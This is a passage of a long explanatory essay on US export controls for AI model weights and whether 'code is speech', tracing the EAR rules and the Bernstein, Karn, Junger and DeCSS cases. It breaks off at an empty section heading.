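# Export controls on AI model weights and the "code is speech" cases

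## What are model weights, export controls and free-speech scrutiny?

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending the learned numbers of an AI model to another country or to a foreign person. The United States first issued such a control in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would withdraw the control. In June 2026 it used export law against a related activity, restricting foreign access for eighteen days to two models that ran on their provider's servers. Opponents of such measures often reply that "code is speech". The phrase comes from lawsuits of the 1990s over encryption software (programs that scramble messages), especially *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician's challenge to the rule that he needed a licence to publish his code. If the reply is right, the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars laws "abridging the freedom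 of speech", protects at least some of what people do with weights. Judging that argument requires knowing how a model works, what counts as an export, and how American courts test rules that affect speech.

### Weights, code and access

An AI model uses arithmetic to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that help determine what output a given input produces, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy. For example, one tiny piece of a model might receive two numbers, x and y, and pass on 0.8x − 0.3y. The 0.8 and the −0.3 are weights, while the plan of the calculation (multiply each incoming number by something, then add) is part of the model's architecture. A program sets the weights during training by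 running the model on many examples and adjusting them little by little until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants.

A large model chains together an enormous number of these sums, with other steps in between. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

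Running the finished model on a new input is called inference. It takes the weights, the architecture, a program that carries out the calculation, and suitable hardware. Without the architecture, the weights are a long list of numbers with no stated use. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, explains that the weights and architecture together make up the entire working model.

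The encryption lawsuits concerned program code, which comes in two forms. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one of those suits, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described source code as instructions in a programming language such as C, which people who know the language can read. Object code represents the same instructions as a string of 0s and 1s that a processor can execute directly. A program called a compiler translates source code into object code. Weights fit neither description well, because no programmer types them and a processor doesn't execute them but reads them as data for another program. This mismatch matters immediately for export law, which treats source code and object code differently, but whether it matters to the free-speech question is a hard problem.

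A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The developer can still offer the public hosted access, in which users send prompts to the provider's server, where inference happens, and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights file. NTIA describes several consequences. People who have the file can train the model further for their own purposes, which may include removing its safeguards against harmful answers. They can also run it on their own machines, which keeps their data private and prevents the developer from seeing what they do. And the developer cannot take the file back. For example, the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even when a file is removed from an ordinary website, users still have the copies they made.

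The line between open and closed models is not sharp. A developer may give weights only to vetted researchers, or may ask downloaders to accept limits on use and redistribution, which are hard to enforce. Users of hosted models also find prompts that get around the safeguards. But a provider can cut off access to a hosted model at any time, while a control on open weights can do little unless it comes before release. Such advance controls are the hardest to justify under American free-speech law.

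### How export controls work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules for exports of civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*. Under the Act's statement of policy, the country should use export controls only after full consideration of their economic impact, and only to the extent necessary. One permitted aim is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security.

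A company that wants to send an item abroad must first determine whether it is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734) covers all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, apart from a list of exclusions. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, so the company next looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry there has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the item's category and the reasons for controlling it. The January 2025 rule, for instance, created ECCN 4E091 for certain closed weights. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

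The classification, destination, recipient and intended use then determine whether the company needs a licence, which is advance permission from BIS, and whether an exception applies. BIS can also impose a licence requirement outside the list by sending a company a confidential letter, called an is-informed letter, saying that a particular export now requires a licence. The June 2026 order took this form, as Harvard Law Review recounts.

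Under the statute, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", including by email. If a person in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law also treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads a controlled blueprint in a Texas office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. A foreign person here is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. The term also covers foreign companies and governments.

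Two limits on the deemed-export rule matter for weights. First, the rule covers technology and source code, and BIS expressly excludes object code. Second, the rule requires a "release", which happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. Merely being near a locked server is not a release, because it reveals neither.

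Much depends on how the EAR classifies weights. "Technology" means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities, and it may take almost any form. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Defense Department's technology-security agency (DTSA), reproduces regulatory text that lists blueprints, formulae, tables and models as examples. "Models" is an engineering term there, so its inclusion does not settle whether AI models are covered. A file of learned numbers can plausibly count as a table of information necessary for using an AI system. It can also count as a component of software, and the deemed-export rule does not cover software other than source code.

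Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption of a set standard, gives no third party the means of decryption, and does not intentionally store the file in a country on a BIS list of arms-embargo destinations. Giving a foreigner access only to the encrypted file is not a release either. Anyone who hands over a password, key or other access information, knowing that it will release controlled material without the required licence, needs the same authorisation as for the material itself.

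Of the EAR's exclusions, the one for published material matters most for open weights. Under eCFR's continuously updated *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. This can be done through open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, public conferences or a website that anyone can visit. Separate exclusions cover fundamental research, university catalogue courses and patents.

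The exclusion has exceptions, so publication does not automatically remove an item from the EAR. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Certain files for making firearms also stay under the EAR when someone posts them online in a format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. For the firearm files, regulators considered what a machine could do with the file, not only whether it had been published.

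### How courts test rules that touch speech

Almost any rule can affect speech, so American courts look at what a rule regulates and why. Some rules govern what people say, write or print. Others govern expressive conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. Most govern conduct that carries no message, such as driving a car or shipping a lathe. Among rules that govern expression, courts distinguish content-based rules, which depend on the subject matter or message, from content-neutral rules, which depend on something else, such as the time or volume of the speech.

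The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the tests that courts apply to different kinds of rules. A content-based rule normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule is the least speech-restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the interest must be important and the rule not substantially broader than necessary. Rational-basis review, the most lenient test, requires only a reasonable relation to some legitimate interest. Courts have been less consistent about rules that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct and burden speech incidentally. They sometimes apply intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a standard close to rational basis, which makes a case about weights harder to predict.

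The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that required certain websites with sexual content to verify their visitors' ages. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, while the appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it stand. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, because in its view the law regulated minors' access to material they had no right to see and burdened adults only incidentally, and it upheld the law. The three dissenting justices saw the burden on speech as direct and would have applied strict scrutiny, because the amount of sexual expression on a site triggered the duty to verify ages.

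The classic test for expressive conduct comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to win others over to his antiwar beliefs, and a court convicted him under a law against knowingly destroying such cards. He argued that the burning was speech. The justices refused to accept that a limitless variety of conduct becomes speech whenever someone intends to express an idea by it. They went on to assume that his act had enough of a message to bring in the First Amendment, and held that a rule with an incidental effect on expression is valid if it meets four conditions:

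1. The rule lies within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest.

O'Brien lost because the cards proved that a man had registered and helped draft boards stay in touch with him, and because the law forbade destroying one in private just as much as before a crowd. The third condition often decides the outcome. A law against burning draft cards *in protest* would have failed it. The fourth is now less strict than it sounds. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court repeated that intermediate scrutiny does not require a government to choose the least restrictive means.

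A government cannot qualify for a more lenient test just by calling the speech it restricts "conduct". In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado defended the ban as a regulation of treatment, but Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who challenged it, only talks with her clients. The Court held, eight to one, that the law as applied to her regulated speech based on viewpoint, whatever its effect on practitioners who use physical methods. Under the opinion, a restriction on speech can count as incidental to conduct in two situations. Either the speech is integrally related to separately unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell contraband, or the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, a ban on outdoor fires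 does not face strict scrutiny even if it stops someone from burning a flag.

The *Chiles* opinion relies on an earlier case whose subject is closer to export control, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbade "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations. That usually means money or weapons, but the government threatened to prosecute people for giving such groups training and expert advice, and the Court held that this application regulated speech by its content. The government still won on national-security grounds, so strict scrutiny evidently does not defeat every law, though it defeats most.

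Some rules are also open to objection as prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance or require official permission first. Courts disfavour these more than later punishment, which follows a trial about words the public has already heard. A censor can keep the public from ever hearing them, and an official who answers for every harmful approval but for no wrongful refusal has good reason to refuse. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court applied a heavy presumption against prior restraints and refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. It has tolerated some licensing schemes, such as film censorship, but *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of going to court, and face a prompt judicial ruling.

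An export licence is permission in advance. Nobody calls that censorship when the item is a lathe.

### One file, six acts

Suppose a company in California has trained a large model and holds its weights in a single file. The company, or someone who works there, could do six things with the file, and a rule might apply to any of them.

- (a) *The company keeps the file locked on a server in California.* No one sends or reveals anything, so there is no export. A government might nonetheless require strong locks. Does a duty to guard a file restrict anyone's speech?

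- (b) *The company copies the file to its own data centre abroad.* This is a transmission out of the country, but the company is both sender and recipient. Does such a copy communicate anything? And if encryption keeps the transfer from being an export, what happens when the company decrypts the file abroad to run the model?

- (c) *An engineer hands the file to a foreign colleague in the California office.* The deemed-export rule applies if weights are technology or source code, and may not apply if they are some other kind of software. Researchers share work in order to exchange ideas. Is handing over weights an exchange of that sort, or more like handing over a machine part?

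- (d) *The company sells the file to a foreign firm.* This is the plainest export of the six. Selling a thing does not strip it of First Amendment protection, or bookshops would have none. Does a private sale of weights to one buyer resemble the sale of a book, or the sale of equipment?

- (e) *The company posts the file for anyone to download.* Posting normally brings the published exclusion into play, though a download licence that limits redistribution puts even that in doubt. If the government withdrew the exclusion for weights and required a licence before posting, would the requirement be a prior restraint?

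- (f) *A foreign customer uses the model remotely.* The file stays in California. Prompts come in and answers go out. Has the company exported the model, or released it? And if the answers are speech, whose speech does a ban on access restrict?

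## What did the encryption cases decide about computer code?

Daniel Bernstein wanted to post a short encryption program where anyone could download it, as the company in act (e) does with its weights. In 1995 he sued for the right to do so without a licence, and he won four rulings in a row, none of which binds any court today. Two other suits, *Karn v. Department of State* and *Junger v. Daley*, challenged the same controls, and only *Junger* left a precedent.

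### Snuffle and the munitions list

Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method he named Snuffle. Snuffle scrambles messages with a secret key and a one-way hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed size from which nobody can practically recover the input. At every 32nd character, the program adds the key to some stored data, hashes the sum, and uses the output to disguise the characters that follow.

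Bernstein built his encryption program around a hash function partly as a protest. Export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which he thought absurd because anyone could turn a published hash function into an encryption system. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left the hash function out. Judge Betty Fletcher noted in the appeals court's opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), that the program could not encrypt anything until a reader added a hash function and compiled the result.

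Bernstein described the method in a paper, using English and equations, and in C source code, with one file to encrypt and another to decrypt. He later added English instructions that restated the source code almost line by line.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work on Snuffle, an encryption system he had developed. The Department then controlled encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for weapons exports, and its munitions list put encryption software under "Auxiliary Military Equipment". Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's December 1996 ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* describes the letters that followed. The Department answered in August 1992 that Snuffle was a defence article and needed a licence, although a commercial product containing Snuffle might not. Bernstein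 could not tell whether this answer covered his paper, so in July 1993 he asked again and listed five items separately. In October the Department told him that all five were defence articles.

Officials treated a mathematics paper as a munition for nearly two years. They reversed this position in June 1995, four months after Bernstein sued, writing that only the two code files were on the munitions list. They classed the instructions as technical data. A year later they explained that Bernstein could publish or teach the instructions, but would need a licence if he intended to help a foreign person operate encryption software.

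MIT Press had similar trouble, according to the *Brief for the Appellee* that Bernstein's lawyers, Cohn, Tien and colleagues, filed in the appeals court. The publisher had asked whether it could publish an academic book containing encryption source code, and the government opened a file, waited for months and then declined to answer. The brief also cites a 1978 memorandum in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel warned that the controls lacked limits on official discretion.

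### Three district rulings and a change of department

Judge Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled three times in the 1990s on *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. The government first asked her to dismiss the suit, arguing that source code was conduct, not speech. It relied on the test from the flag-burning cases, which asks whether a person meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it. In April 1996, Patel answered that courts use this test only when nobody has used words, and Bernstein had written something down. She found no meaningful difference between a high-level programming language and German or French.

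Judge Patel also considered it irrelevant that the code was useful. Recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are useful too, and a player piano roll directs an instrument without any musician reading it, yet all of these are speech. She wrote that object code operates as a language, but that remark was not part of her decision, which held only that source code is speech and that the suit could go ahead.

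In December 1996 Judge Patel went further and held that the ITAR licensing scheme for encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had already ordered, on 15 November, the transfer of most encryption products from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as government lawyers told an appeals court in a *Supplemental Brief for the Appellees* (1996). Commerce issued its rules on 30 December. In a 2002 filing, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government denied that the change was a response to Patel's ruling, pointing out that the President had acted three weeks before it. The government conceded in the same filing that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy.

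Clinton's order contained a sentence that would carry much of the government's case. It said that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity", not because of any informational value. The Commerce rules nevertheless treated encryption more harshly than other software under the EAR:

- Posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the publisher took adequate precautions against transfers abroad.
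- The exclusions for published material, fundamental research and teaching did not apply to encryption software.
- Neither did the relief that other exporters could claim when foreigners could already get the same item elsewhere.

Cohn and colleagues observed that a person therefore needed a licence to post a program on an American site even if anyone could already download it from an Australian one. Unlicensed export carried penalties of up to $250,000 and ten years in prison.

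Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the new rules as well. She ruled on constitutional grounds after rejecting his argument from statute. The export law had lapsed, so the EAR rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which denies the President power over exports of "informational materials". Bernstein argued that this exemption covered his software. Patel held that it did not extend to items that the government controlled under the lapsed law's national security and foreign policy provisions.

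On the constitutional question, Judge Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) gave no weight to the regulations' phrase about functional capacity. The rules required scholars to get a licence to teach, publish, speak at conferences or write to colleagues if doing so involved encryption source code. Patel thought both sides had exaggerated. Bernstein's lawyers had argued as if the consequences of speech never mattered, and the government's lawyers as if one could separate what code does from what it communicates. She insisted that her ruling did not free encryption from all regulation. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, and within weeks she suspended it while the government appealed.

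### The Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning

In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed Patel's judgment by 2 to 1. Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

Bernstein had never applied for a licence under the Commerce rules. Someone who objects to a licensing scheme usually has to apply and be refused before suing, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks. A person can challenge a licensing rule on its face if the rule is closely enough connected to expression and gives officials real power to favour some speakers or messages over others. Fletcher therefore had to decide how much discretion the officials had and whether source code is expression.

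Officials clearly had discretion, because they decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and no rule defined that standard. The *Lakewood* court had called a "public interest" standard illusory, and Fletcher saw little difference between the two. The government promised that its officials would not discriminate by content. She replied that such a promise could not make the rule valid, since people who depend on an official's goodwill start to censor themselves whether or not the official ever abuses the power.

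To decide whether source code is expression, Fletcher asked what programmers use it for. Her best illustration came from the testimony of Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT. The definition of the square root of 2 (the number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself) doesn't tell anyone how to find it, but an ancient procedure does. The procedure is to guess a number, divide 2 by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. Abelson wrote the procedure in a few lines of the programming language Lisp. A reader of those lines learns the method more precisely than English easily allows. She concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

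The government did not seriously deny this. It argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a machine without informing anyone, and that the export rules were aimed only at this capacity. Fletcher replied that source code controls nothing until a compiler has translated it. This is the weaker of her two answers, because compiling takes a few keystrokes, and Patel had dismissed a similar argument from Bernstein's own side as specious. Her other answer, which she considered more important, was that expression does not lose its protection because it also has some practical use. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not give the government the power to license speech.

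She also rejected the claim that the export rules were laws of general application, like a building code that a newspaper must obey when it builds a printing plant. Officials seldom get a chance to use a building permit against a newspaper, but the export rules specifically named encryption source code, so they routinely put scientific writing before a licensing officer.

In a footnote that matters for export law, Fletcher rejected the possible defense that the rules left Bernstein free to speak to Americans. The right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, not a foreigner's right to listen, and losing a foreign audience burdens a speaker just as losing a domestic one does. The rules also restricted speech within the United States, since they covered conversations with foreign nationals there and any website that foreigners could open.

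The scheme also lacked the procedures that might have saved it, failing two of the *Freedman* requirements for licensing speech. First, officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and an internal appeal had only to end "within a reasonable time". Second, an applicant who lost could not go to court. Because these two defects were enough, Fletcher did not decide whether *Freedman* also required the government to start the court case and prove its point there.

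The panel held that four features together made the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint: it required a licence before publication, applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. Not all software is expressive, she wrote, and much of it "surely is not".

The Bernstein panel left several questions open. It expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had given the court evidence about its expressive uses. Later readers overlook this limit more often than the others. The panel also did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, so it never said which level of scrutiny they would face if the government repaired the procedures. It did not need to apply the exception for publications that would directly and imminently endanger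 national security, because the government did not claim that Snuffle was one. Judge Fletcher suggested that controls on encryption might also threaten privacy and anonymous speech, but she did not decide those issues.

The relief was broader than the reasoning behind it. Patel's declaration had covered encryption devices and related technology as well as software. Fletcher accepted that Commerce would probably have controlled object code and hardware even if it could not control source code. But the definitions in the regulations were so entangled that the court would have had to rewrite them line by line to separate the two, so she let the whole declaration stand.

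### A hesitant vote and a dissent

One judge in the majority, Myron Bright, had reservations. He joined Fletcher's opinion because programmers communicate with one another in source code. But in a short concurrence he also accepted that encryption code is meant to control computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that respect. He thought the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

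Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that a scholar like Bernstein uses source code to express ideas, and he thought Bernstein might well win a challenge limited to his own activities. But he denied that Bernstein could have the whole scheme struck down. Nelson saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He reasoned that most people who obtain it cannot read it and do not want to discuss it, but want to keep their messages secret. He therefore concluded that exporting it, unlike picketing or handing out leaflets, is not conduct commonly associated with expression. He added that the EAR covered encryption hardware as well as software but did not cover printed articles containing source code, which suggested that the government was trying to control the machine rather than the ideas.

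The judges disagreed mainly over whether to consider how cryptographers use source code, as Fletcher did, or how everyone who might receive an export uses it, as Nelson did. Fletcher had the better case on the evidence, since Bernstein had filed many expert statements and the government had filed nothing to rebut them. The government had even said that it would control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas the exporter meant to convey. Still, how people use a kind of file is a question of fact, and a better-prepared government might have offered evidence for a different answer.

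### How the case ended

The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's eligible active judges voted to have a larger panel rehear the case. Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) announced the rehearing and withdrew the opinion, but gave no reasons for either.

The larger panel never ruled. In January 2000 Commerce relaxed the controls, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and filed a new complaint in January 2002. Now acting as his own lawyer, he argued in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2002) that he still had standing to sue, which requires a real injury or a credible threat of one.

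At a hearing in October 2002, Tony Coppolino, the Justice Department's lawyer, told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. Researchers at a conference would not have to send an email each time they changed an algorithm, and publishers of books or of assembly language would not need licences. (Assembly language is a readable notation very close to object code.) Patel relied on these assurances and ended the case without deciding whether the rules then in force were constitutional. Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), quotes her as saying that he could return if there was ever "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him for a specific activity.

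Accounts of this ending differ. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, an online archive entry, records summary judgment for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing. The press release is dated 15 October 2003 and describes a dismissal, and McCullagh (2003) reported for the news site CNET that Patel dismissed the suit that day. The accounts may differ on the form of the ruling because the government had asked for either outcome, as the full title of its brief, *Defendants' Reply to Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2002), shows. The difference in date is harder to explain, though two reports from the time support the October date. The accounts agree on the point that matters for later cases, which is that Bernstein's suit ended because he faced no sufficient threat, and not because any court had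 upheld his right to publish under the rules then in force.

Bernstein won every ruling on the merits, but the appeals court withdrew the most important one, and the government won the final judgment after promising not to enforce the export rules against him. The common summary, that Bernstein won and established that code is speech, leaves out the last four years of the case.

### A book, a disk and a web page

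In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The Department replied that anyone could export the book. Karn then asked about a disk with the same source code on it, and the Department classified the disk as a defence article.

Karn sued, and in March 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling, Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled against him. Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the disk but upheld the control under the four-part *O'Brien* test, reasoning that the government was concerned with how easily foreign targets could encode their messages, not with anything the code or its comments expressed. After the transfer to Commerce, the appeals court returned the case to the district court without ruling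 on the First Amendment. There, the government's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* said that Karn wanted to distribute the disk "throughout the world" and that its programs indisputably needed a licence.

The distinction between printed and electronic code has some merit. A person who has only the book must type or scan the code and correct the errors, whereas the disk is ready for a compiler, so a government concerned with what code does has reason to control the disk. But when Patel pressed the government on this at oral argument in 1997, its lawyers conceded that printed code could become a working program with a little more time and skill. Controlling only the electronic version would therefore stop only the less competent, and Patel thought that the people who threaten national security were likely to be the ones willing to take the trouble. Academics had made the same point to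 a commission that Congress had asked to study the rules: "They think terrorists can't type?" Commerce itself seemed uneasy about the exception for printed code, since it reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

The rule also covered ordinary scholarship. The American Association for the Advancement of Science pointed out that its journal *Science* appeared both on paper and online, so the same article could need a licence in one form but not the other.

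Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to post some encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he submitted five programs to the Commerce Department, which found that four were controlled. It told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, including its encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if the text contained controlled software. Junger never applied for one. A district judge in Ohio ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and that people export it mostly to transfer functions, not ideas.

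In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. Like Fletcher, the judges compared source code to forms of expression that few people can read. Most people cannot read a musical score, but musicians use scores to communicate. The Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment unquestionably protects Arnold Schoenberg's music and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. The judges concluded that the First Amendment also protects source code, because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming.

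Where Fletcher asked whether the code's usefulness made it less like speech, the Sixth Circuit treated usefulness as a possible reason for regulation, which a court should weigh under intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that the harms it fears are real and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but they found that the record did not settle whether it did so here. Because the government had just changed its rules, they did not apply the test themselves and sent the case back for the district court to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules on their face.

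Fromer (2001), in *Constitutional Law*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objected that the court had protected too much. She would have applied the test that Patel had set aside, which asks whether the author meant to convey a message and whether the audience was likely to understand it, to each piece of code. She compared code to a recipe that either a cook or a machine might follow. Junger's programs would pass the test because he wrote them for students to read, but a script that a web browser downloads and runs without the user seeing it would fail. Since most code sent over the internet is like that script, she doubted that a challenge to a whole regulation could succeed.

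Her test fits the facts better than a blanket rule. But under it, the same file could be speech when a professor posts it and not when a company ships it, so nobody could tell from the file alone whether a licensing rule was valid. The Sixth Circuit's rule is cruder but easier to apply, and it leaves the hard question for a later stage, where the government has to produce evidence.

### The rules since 2000

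The January 2000 rule removed most of the restrictions that Bernstein and Junger had complained about. People could now publish encryption source code without a licence or prior review, provided they charged no fee or royalty on products that others built with it. They only had to send the government the internet address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. The Commerce Department also allowed most commercial exports of encryption to private buyers abroad, though many still required a technical review.

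The rule did not abolish the controls, and some programmers remained nervous. After Bernstein's case ended, Brockmeier (2003) wrote on the Linux news site LWN that the outcome was a partial victory, because the criminal penalties were still law and open-source developers had only the government's promise not to use them.

BIS has loosened the requirement further since then. Under section 742.15(b) of the EAR, published encryption source code is now outside the regulations once its publisher has met any duty to notify. Since 2021 that duty has applied only to "non-standard cryptography", which means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. Published object code is also outside the EAR if the source code behind it qualifies. Most open-source projects use standard methods, so they don't have to notify anyone. A student who invented a new cipher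 and posted the code before describing it anywhere else, much as Bernstein hoped to do in 1992, would probably still have to email BIS and the government's encryption coordinator. The old note that separates printed source code from electronic source code is still in the regulations, but it now has little practical effect.

### Which rulings still bind a court

An appeals court's published holding binds later panels of that court and the trial courts beneath it, but a trial court's opinion binds no other judge. Under these rules, very little of the encryption litigation set binding precedent.

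Fletcher's opinion has no binding force, even in the Ninth Circuit, because the court withdrew it. Lawyers can still quote it for its reasoning, as they might quote a law review article. Patel's three opinions remain in the law reports and may persuade other judges. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls her 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment. That fairly describes its influence, but no judge has to follow it, and it concerned regulations that no longer exist. Richey's decision in *Karn*, which favours the government, is not binding either.

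The remaining case is *Junger*, whose holding that the First Amendment protects computer source code binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court's remarks about intermediate scrutiny carry less weight, because it applied no test and said Junger first had to show that he could bring his challenge. It did not decide whether any encryption control was valid.

No appeals court's ruling on that question has survived, largely because the rules kept changing during the suits. Appeals courts returned *Karn* to its trial court because of the transfer to Commerce, and *Bernstein* and *Junger* because of the January 2000 rule. The Supreme Court heard none of the three cases. A developer in California who wants to challenge an export control on software today can cite much sympathetic reasoning from the encryption cases, but no holding from them that a court there must follow.

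## How have courts treated code since the encryption cases?

Since *Junger*, American courts have continued to accept that computer code can be speech and to let governments restrict its distribution. The main lawsuits concern programs that defeat copy protection and files for 3D-printing guns. In both kinds of case, judges had to decide how much it matters that a machine can act on the code.

### The program that unlocked DVDs

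When studios began releasing films on DVD in 1997, they scrambled the discs with an encryption system called CSS. DVD player manufacturers paid for the keys that unscramble a disc and promised to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that no licensed player supported. He wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambles a disc and lets the user copy the film to a hard drive.

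That November Eric Corley, who published a magazine and a website for hackers, posted an article about how Johansen had cracked CSS. He attached the source code and object code of DeCSS because, he later testified, his readers wanted to see the evidence. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids people to "traffic" in technology designed mainly to get round the digital locks on copyrighted works. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that offered it. A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2001), which lawyers usually call *Corley*.

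Judge Jon Newman, who wrote the opinion, accepted most of Corley's argument that code is speech. He reasoned that a novel written in the 1s and 0s of object code would still be a novel, no more obscure than one in Sanskrit, and that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. Newman also treated object code as speech, a question the *Bernstein* panel had left open, because undisputed evidence showed that experienced programmers can read it and often do.

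Newman then considered whom a programmer is communicating with. The same court had recently decided *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), about a program that told its users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow its signals without second-guessing them. The court let the government require the sellers to register as trading advisers, because customers who follow signals mechanically are not weighing anyone's advice. Newman concluded that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer, may or may not protect what a program tells its user, and can protect code that one programmer shows another.

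Corley still lost because Newman treated code as part speech and part function. People have to read a recipe, understand it and decide to cook before it produces anything, but they can run DeCSS with a click without understanding any of it. The ban was content-neutral because Congress had restricted DeCSS only for its capacity to make a computer unscramble a disc. It passed intermediate scrutiny because Corley had suggested no narrower way to stop instant worldwide distribution.

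One difficulty is that a program does nothing until somebody runs it, and the law usually blames the person who misuses information more than the person who published it. Kaplan had answered this objection in a passage that Newman quoted at length. Kaplan reasoned that many people will bypass a security measure if they get the chance, and that everyone who receives a decryption program can pass on perfect copies, so it was only rational to assume that people would use such a program once it was released. This argument depends on the facts, and it fit DeCSS unusually well because anyone who ran the program on a protected disc was doing what Congress wanted to prevent. It would be harder to make about a program with many lawful uses.

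### Kerr's padlock

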